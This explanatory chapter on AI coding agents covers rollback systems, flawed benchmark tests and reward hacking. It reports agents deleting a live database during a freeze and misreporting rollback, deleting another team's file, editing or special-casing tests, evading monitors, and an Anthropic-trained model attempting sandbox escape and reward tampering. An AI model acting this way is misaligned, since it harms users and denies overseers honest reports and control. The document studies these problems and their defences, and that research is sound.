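| Whole sandbox (E2B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Restoring only part of the state can cause new errors. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. If the user restores only the files, the history may still contain a passing test result for code that no longer exists. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that a program left running while its files are restored may keep using the newer contents from memory.

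Saving a whole sandbox after every step slows an agent down. Dong and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds to save a sandbox with E2B and 0.4 seconds to restore it. That delay is minor for a person undoing one mistake, but some agents search for a solution by trying several actions from the same point and returning to the most promising result. With existing systems, these agents spent 39 to 51% of their time saving and restoring sandboxes.

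An average step in these searches changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only what changed. Saving a checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model anyway, and returning to one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. This reduced saving and restoring to 1 to 2% of the time. DeltaBox can also make up to 64 copies of one prepared sandbox so that agents can try different solutions in parallel.

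### Changes outside the sandbox

None of these checkpoints restores a database that runs elsewhere. In July 2025, an agent on the development platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable".

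The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he got the data back. Fortune says he recovered it manually, whereas Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by the news site LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Replit's documentation already said that a rollback reverses database changes, according to the technology site The Stack. Lemkin could recover the data because the platform's checkpoints covered the database, but he nearly didn't try because he believed the agent. An interface that lists the available checkpoints independently of the agent would avoid that risk. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is no more reliable than its claim about the rollback, since the same model generated both.

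Replit afterwards began separating development databases from live ones automatically, which keeps an agent's experiments away from real data. But some agents must change live data, and many database services offer no checkpoints. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between the agent and the database and prepares an undo for each change. It copies the affected rows before an update or deletion, and records which rows an insertion adds. To roll back, it undoes the changes in reverse order, restoring old rows and deleting new ones, and then restores the sandbox to the matching point. It keeps the agent's conversation and adds a note about the rollback, so the agent has a record of what has changed and what it has already tried.

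In tests on system administration, software builds and databases, tasks took 1 to 3% longer with Planarian. Its guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, which is often untrue of a busy company database. Branching is harder, because copies of an agent that share a database can interfere with each other. Planarian therefore blocks the new copy from using the database unless the database can branch too.

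Planarian refuses any request it can't undo. This protects the user, but it rules out useful actions such as sending an email. A second message can correct the first but can't make the recipient forget it, and withdrawing a published software package doesn't remove it from computers where it's already installed. The scaffold can instead hold such an action back, for example by saving the email as a draft until a person has checked the rest of the work. Guo and colleagues note that a user can cancel a delayed action only before the scaffold releases it.

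## Why do test suites written for programmers misjudge agents' work?

A person checking an agent's code usually starts by running the project's tests. Programmers write these tests mainly to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. For example, the malformed-line test that the log program's maintainer added will fail if a colleague later breaks her fix. The colleague can also read the old discussion, ask the maintainer what she meant, and correct the test if it is too strict. Somebody also reviews the code, so the tests needn't catch every mistake.

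In most coding benchmarks, only the tests determine whether an agent's work passes. The agent gets a description of the problem but can't see the tests or ask what they require, and nobody reads its code. Suppose a bug report says that a program crashes on malformed lines. If the maintainer's fix prints "skipped 1 line" and her test checks for that message, an agent's fix that skips the line silently would satisfy the bug report but fail the test. The test can also pass an incomplete fix. If the malformed line in the test is missing only its last field, a fix that still crashes when the first field is missing would pass.

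### How SWE-bench scores a fix

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built tasks automatically from the history of twelve Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests without and with each fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

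To score an agent, the evaluation harness applies its changes (its patch) to the old code and runs two groups of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, so a single unfair test is enough to reject a correct fix. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a wrong fix can easily go unnoticed if that test doesn't exercise the mistake.

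### Requirements that nobody told the agent

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses one task to explain why the original SWE-bench underestimated agents. In the task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn notices that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass, an agent must make the function warn that the argument is obsolete, in the exact words the developers settled on in a discussion the agent never sees.

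OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers for each. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its reviewers found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

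That estimate was probably too low. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description. The audit covered only hard tasks, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks it found are already 16% of the benchmark's 500.

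One of these tasks is to make the code checker pylint read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the first check runs. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three bugs, though only one is in the description.

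A program can detect some of these faults. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds such tasks automatically, checks for tests that can't start on the old code, for example because they need a function that doesn't exist yet. Its developers consider tasks with such tests unsuitable for a benchmark. The pylint task is one of these, but the check might miss the SymPy task, because somebody has to compare that task's tests with its text to see that the text leaves out two of the bugs.

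### Wrong fixes that pass

Weak tests can instead let incorrect patches pass. In a task from the plotting library seaborn, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values. The original test removes values from both coordinates, *x* and *y*. One agent's patch passes this test but raises an error when only *x* has missing values. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the mistake by having a language model write additional tests and looking for tests that the human fix passed and the agent's fix failed.

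Some errors came from the evaluation harness instead of the tests. The harness parses test results from a text log, and in one task from the web framework Django, it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. After fixing the parser, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that the harness had marked as passing, and the tests they added exposed 92.

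SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which leaves out many of the project's existing tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the test files on patches from three agents. They found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed, and the agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

They then had a model write tests to expose differences in behaviour between each patch and the human fix, and found them in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not settle the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches were certainly wrong.

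The harshest audit is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5 write tests for code that the human fix affects but no existing test runs. GPT-5 also wrote subtly faulty versions of the human fix that still passed, then wrote new tests to catch them. The researchers applied the stricter tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents.

| Audit | Passing patches | Method | Judged wrong |
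|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* tests, rerun for *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | Tests written by a model | 1.0% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 | All of the projects' own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877, of which 77 by hand | Differences from the human fix | About 11% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | Tests aimed at likely mistakes | 19.8% |

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong despite passing the tests. Error rates differ between studies partly because some methods find more mistakes, and partly because the researchers disagree about what counts as a mistake.

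In the example that opens *SWE-ABS*, an agent had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail a new test in which the password is a number. The issue, as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could argue that the new test also demands an unstated detail. The researchers checked all 500 tasks for this problem, found that their new tests were too closely tied to the human fix in 53, and corrected those. Without these 53 tasks, 1,683 patches (15.2%) are rejected instead of 2,184.

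The stricter tests lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth. The drop in scores is better established than the new ranking, because first and fifth place are now only 3.2 points apart, and an unchanged agent's score can vary by more than that between runs.

### Answers seen in training

SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on them. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on tasks from that year as on earlier ones. But the models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in either group, so memory could have made only a small difference.

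By 2026 there were much clearer signs that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in the benchmark, over 15 turns, and checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced a human fix from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the benchmark each model has memorized.

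Memory is especially useful when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A model working only from the description would probably have failed, even if it was better at programming.

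OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The benchmark's flaws matter most when comparing different companies' models, because each model may have memorised different tasks. They matter less in the scaffold comparisons described earlier, which run the same model on the same tests each time.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. A separate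 audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too weak.

OpenAI traces the misjudgments to the tasks' origin in pull requests. Contributors and maintainers often work out what they want over a long exchange, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always describe the same job. The tests in a pull request are written to confirm one specific change, not to serve as a general standard for whether the issue is solved.

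The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Memorised answers and shortcuts may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

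### How the two kinds of error combine

Suppose an agent truly solves a share *p* of the tasks. The tests reject a share *r* of its correct fixes and accept a share *a* of its wrong ones. Its measured score is

*m* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If the agent solves 70% of the tasks, and the tests reject 10% of correct fixes and accept 5% of wrong ones, then

*m* = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.63 + 0.015 = 64.5%.

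On the same tests, a perfect agent would score 90%, and an agent that got everything wrong would score 5%. The tests thus compress a 100-point scale into 85 points, so a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The two errors cancel when an agent truly solves a third of the tasks. Scores are too high for weaker agents and too low for stronger ones, so the same benchmark can overstate models' ability when it is new and understate it a few years later, once models have improved.

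Solving the equation for *p* corrects published scores only if the error rates are the same for every agent. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports on an audit by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each three times, and used a language model to judge the patches. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. With those rates, a perfect agent would score 76%, yet the best model has scored 80.3%. The 30 tasks may not be representative, or the judge may have made mistakes. A model that has memorized the names the tests require would also have fewer correct fixes rejected than other models.

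Wang, Pradel and Liu's results also suggest that test suites misjudge some agents' work more often than others'. One of their three agents, LearnByInteract, led another, OpenHands, by 7.2 points. Without the patches that behaved differently from the human fix, the lead was 2.2 points.

### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers may not want a patch even if it does what the issue asks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

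The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

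Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which functional tests aren't meant to measure. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints. All five models are well behind today's best.

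METR found little sign that tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing. Maintainers can also reject a patch that works, so this comparison doesn't reveal every unfair test.

### A checklist for benchmarks

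Benchmarks outside software repair have similar problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides them into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. It has *outcome validity* if the score correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these definitions into specific checks and adds others for how benchmark makers report results.

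To ensure task validity, for example, makers should clear all traces of earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment so it doesn't change after release. They should also write a program that solves each task, to prove a solution exists. For outcome validity, people should verify the tests, and the makers should measure how much of the code the tests run. Makers should also publish the effect of any faults they can't remove, the statistical uncertainty, and the scores of trivial agents.

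Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find flaws in a test suite. In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service representative, and 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The benchmark counts these tasks as solved if the database stays the same, so an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

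Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points because its random tests never changed the shape of the data. But OSWorld understated one agent's success in its web-browser tasks by 28 points because the websites had changed since its makers wrote the checks.

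### What the repairs cost

The cheapest repair is to run the tests that a project already has, which takes only computing time. In Wang, Pradel and Liu's study, this would have caught 7.8% of the patches that passed. Writing new tests with a model is also fairly cheap. *UTBoost* cost $1.60 a task in model fees, plus 300 hours on cloud servers and a manual review by two researchers. It improved the tests for only ten tasks in the *SWE-ABS* comparison, so the model fees come to $80 for each improved task. *SWE-ABS* improved 251 tasks at $4.98 each. Somebody then has to check that the new tests aren't too strict. Both projects re-examined only patches that had passed, so neither could reinstate a correct patch that the original tests had rejected.

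Human review can find both kinds of fault, but it takes far more work. SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 reviews (three for each of 1,699 tasks), and at least 82 flawed tasks still got through. Discarding every doubtful task also left fewer long tasks in the benchmark. Agents can now do much of the search for faults. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's agents and the engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases, although the agents missed many of the weak tests.

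New tasks reduce the problem of memorised answers. *SWE-Factory* turned 269 of 671 issues into usable tasks for $0.045 each in model fees. But tasks collected automatically from public projects can inherit those projects' faults. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a much larger collection made this way, includes a study of seven models on 300 tasks. Some of the task descriptions depended on outside web pages, which an agent without network access can't read.

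Datacurve used a slower method for DeepSWE, writing its 113 tasks from scratch. According to Epoch AI, it never submitted the solutions to the projects. Datacurve also wrote each task's checks by hand to test what the program does, regardless of how the code is named or structured. In Datacurve's own audit, these checks rejected 1.1% of correct solutions and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. However, the benchmark is small, extending it takes skilled programmers, and its tasks will no longer be new to later models that train on public copies. Keeping tasks private would delay this, but it would also prevent the kind of outside audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench.

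Graders can also score work against a rubric, a list of qualities with a scale for each, instead of marking it pass or fail. METR's maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes but gave them an average rating of about 90%, so the ratings showed that many of the objections were minor. Experts write private tasks for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and trained reviewers grade the results, a process OpenAI calls "resource-intensive". Using a language model as the grader costs much less, but whoever builds the grader has to test it too. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the model judge accepted an empty reply as correct for some questions.

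## What happens when an agent can pass a test without doing the task?

Faulty tests can misjudge an agent that honestly tries to solve a task. An agent can also exploit a test to get a high score in a way the task's makers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the agent repairing the log program can't stop the crash. It could delete the test with the malformed line, or add code that recognises that one line and returns the expected answer. The tests would then pass, but the program would still crash on the next bad log.

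A programmer could also pass a test without doing the task. In most projects the tests are in the same folder as the code, because she has to read them, run them and sometimes correct them. She could delete one, but a colleague would see the deletion in review and ask about it. An evaluation harness often gives an agent the same access to the tests without anyone reviewing its changes.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately built such a workspace in *EvilGenie*. Its folder contains a draft solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and the agent can view, edit and run all three. Machine-learning projects judged by a single number have a similar weakness. An agent can raise that number by changing how the program calculates it, or by training on the data reserved for the final test (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026).

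Evaluators sometimes accidentally leave the answer where an agent can find it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered the solution to a security exercise in a configuration file that the evaluators had left accessible.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Cheating is hard to count because a successful cheat and a real solution get the same score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. They took repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains and a second one contradicts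 it, so the same call would have to return both 2 and 3.

The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test is wrong, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. The researchers discarded repair tasks whose tests still passed with the original human fix or the unchanged code, which left 349 repair tasks and 103 contest problems in each version.

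GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, including code that recognised a particular test or gave different answers to the same call.

Some of these cheats are worse than others. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed a false assertion in a scikit-learn test, reversed it, and explained why in a comment. A programmer with permission to edit the tests might have done the same. In a Django task, GPT-5 created a value that counts as equal to any string, so that two contradictory checks would both pass. That change would have introduced a bug into the software.

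The rates measure what agents do when they can't pass honestly, so they don't tell us how often agents cheat in everyday work. The eight models are also old. Among them, the more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no such trend in security tests of later models. AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model affects cheating more than capability alone does.

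### Cheating on tasks that agents can solve

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

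| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than the one in *ImpossibleBench*. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. *ImpossibleBench* would not detect this, since the agent didn't exploit a test.

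Small gaps in the table may not be real. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a consistent weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as one that cheated in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes its judgments harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers.

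Cheating can also inflate capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 security exercises with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The other 15.4 points, or 37% of all passes, came from cheats such as looking up a published solution.

Earlier audits found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a US government review, by CAISI, that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, Cybench. The review covered older models, and its main results counted only successful cheats. It found that failed attempts were much more common.

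Not every model cheats in every test. AISI detected cheating attempts by all the models it checked, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates as low as 0% among 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. How often a model cheats can depend as much on the task as on the model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one benchmark.

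### What a model learns from exploitable tasks

Developers also use tasks like these to train models. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task and an automatic scorer. The model attempts the task many times, the scorer rewards some of the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, including any cheating that the scorer rewards.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly training can make cheating more common. Assume that after each round, the share of cheats among the model's attempts equals their share among the attempts rewarded in that round. If a cheat passes with probability *h* and an honest attempt with probability *s*, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by *h*/*s*.

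Suppose the model cheats in 1% of attempts, every cheat passes, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. The odds of cheating grow fivefold each round, so the share of attempts that cheat rises from 1% to 4.8%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds. If the task is impossible, only cheating earns a reward, so the model cheats every time after one round. Real training changes a model more gradually and also improves its honest attempts, but an exploitable scorer pushes it in the same direction.

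To reverse this, a detector has to make *h* smaller than *s*. One that catches 95% of cheats reduces *h* to 0.05, which is enough if honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Imperfect detection is least effective on the hardest tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass. If only 2% of them pass, the odds of cheating still grow 2.5-fold each round with the same detector.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this problem affected the company's own training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. By spring, staff were adding environments faster than the company's systems could check them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about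 a month while it rebuilt the system and the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks, misconfiguration or other problems, and put them back only after fixing them.

To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments where a model had already cheated during training or reviewers had found a way to cheat. It then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, some based on security incidents from that summer.

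The resulting model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

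The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. A better control would be a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments, because it would separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training on the same tasks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention such a control.

Another language model generated the results of every tool call, so the experiment doesn't show how often the trained model would attack real systems. Every environment in the experiment was exploitable, while most environments in normal production training were not. The result comes from one developer, and Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause of misaligned behaviour, either in general or in the incidents it had reported.

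Evidence from other experiments is mixed. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the abstract of an earlier Anthropic study, which also trained a model on real coding environments where it could cheat. The model later attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors, but the researchers had first taught it about reward hacking through prompts or specially written documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports cheating without such severe misbehaviour when reinforcement learning was the only training. The documents may therefore explain part of the earlier result.

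The prompt used during training can also change what a model learns. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, models Anthropic encouraged to cheat in training showed the least misalignment afterwards, and those it warned against cheating showed the most. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Anthropic says it uses this method as a backstop for cheats its checks miss. The method limits the harm from cheating but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

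A model can also learn to infer what its grader rewards. OpenAI calls this "reward-seeking" and reports that several leading models explicitly reasoned about their graders at some point in training, without special prompting. Such a model might behave well only where it expects a grader to reward it, which would make good test results less reassuring.

### Hiding and locking the tests

The simplest defence is to hide the tests from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. The few remaining passes mostly came from agents that wrote code general enough to handle unexpected tests, so a pass no longer proved that an agent had cheated.

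Agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks when the tests were hidden. They can't use a failing test to correct a mistake, and they may fail a test that requires an unstated name or message. Hiding the tests also doesn't help if the answer is available elsewhere. CAISI found that o3 had solved two tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading newer versions of the code online, in which the maintainers had already fixed the bugs.

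Evaluators can hide only some of the tests. *EvilGenie* holds back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. An agent that has memorised the visible answers should fail the hidden tests. But Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests improved the detection of cheating very little, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases. A genuine attempt with a bug can also fail a hidden test, so failing one doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

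A second defence is to let the agent read the tests but not change them. The evaluation harness can enforce this by restoring the original test files before it scores the work. In CAISI's review of SWE-bench Verified, agents based on five models edited test files, but none benefited.

Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests brought performance on solvable tasks back up and worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing tests. The scorer and any other files that affect how the tests run need the same protection. Read-only tests don't stop an agent from writing code for the specific cases it can see. In CAISI's review, o4-mini passed five tasks without changing a test. In one of them, a bug made a check inside the program fail, and the model disabled the check instead of fixing the bug.

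### Solvable tasks and a way to stop

Anthropic advises its outside evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another route. Unsolvable tasks also contributed to the incidents of 2026. For a repair task, evaluators can run the fix a human wrote and check that it passes. This catches tasks that are impossible from the start, but not tasks that break later because a server goes offline. A task that passes this check can still be easy to exploit.

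Since evaluators will miss some broken tasks, the agent needs an acceptable way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asks for human help. On the conflicting repair tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Strict instructions also reduce cheating, but not reliably. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop if the tests were wrong. On the harder repair tasks, the strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%.

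In the tests by Kouremetis, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With this prompt, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. A larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the test infrastructure, and a smaller share involved web searches. Four models cheated more when told not to, but some of those increases could be chance because each model had 23 runs per prompt.

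### Reviewing transcripts

A reviewer who reads the transcript can catch cheats that don't show in the score. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators use language models to search for suspicious ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on contest problems. On repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65%. Plausible excuses sometimes misled the monitors. One monitor accepted an agent's claim of "backward compatibility" when the agent had given priority to an outdated setting, the opposite of what the task required.

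Asking the agent whether it cheated is even less reliable. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheat in their written reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI therefore combines an automatic monitor with manual review. It believes no undetected cheat has inflated its published results, but acknowledges that the same methods may work less well on more capable models.

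So far, agents have rarely concealed their misbehavior well. None of the agents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But monitoring only helps if people act on the warnings. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it during training may also learn to avoid detection instead of cheating less. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid this.

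Evaluators can make cheating easier to detect by planting a loophole whose use a program can recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of command-line tasks, so counting cases of cheating doesn't depend on a person or a language model. The method can't count cheating that exploits other, unplanned weaknesses.

Even a cheat that reviewers catch can influence other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did, including kinds of agents that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A harness that lets agents learn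 from each other's work therefore needs to deny cheats credit and also remove them from the shared record.

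## How does an evaluation harness run an agent, and how much does it change the score?

Nearly every score quoted so far came from an evaluation harness. Two examples are Inspect, from the UK's AISI, and Harbor, from the team that created Terminal-Bench. AISI offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect, and Terminal-Bench now runs on Harbor.

### One task, from folder to score

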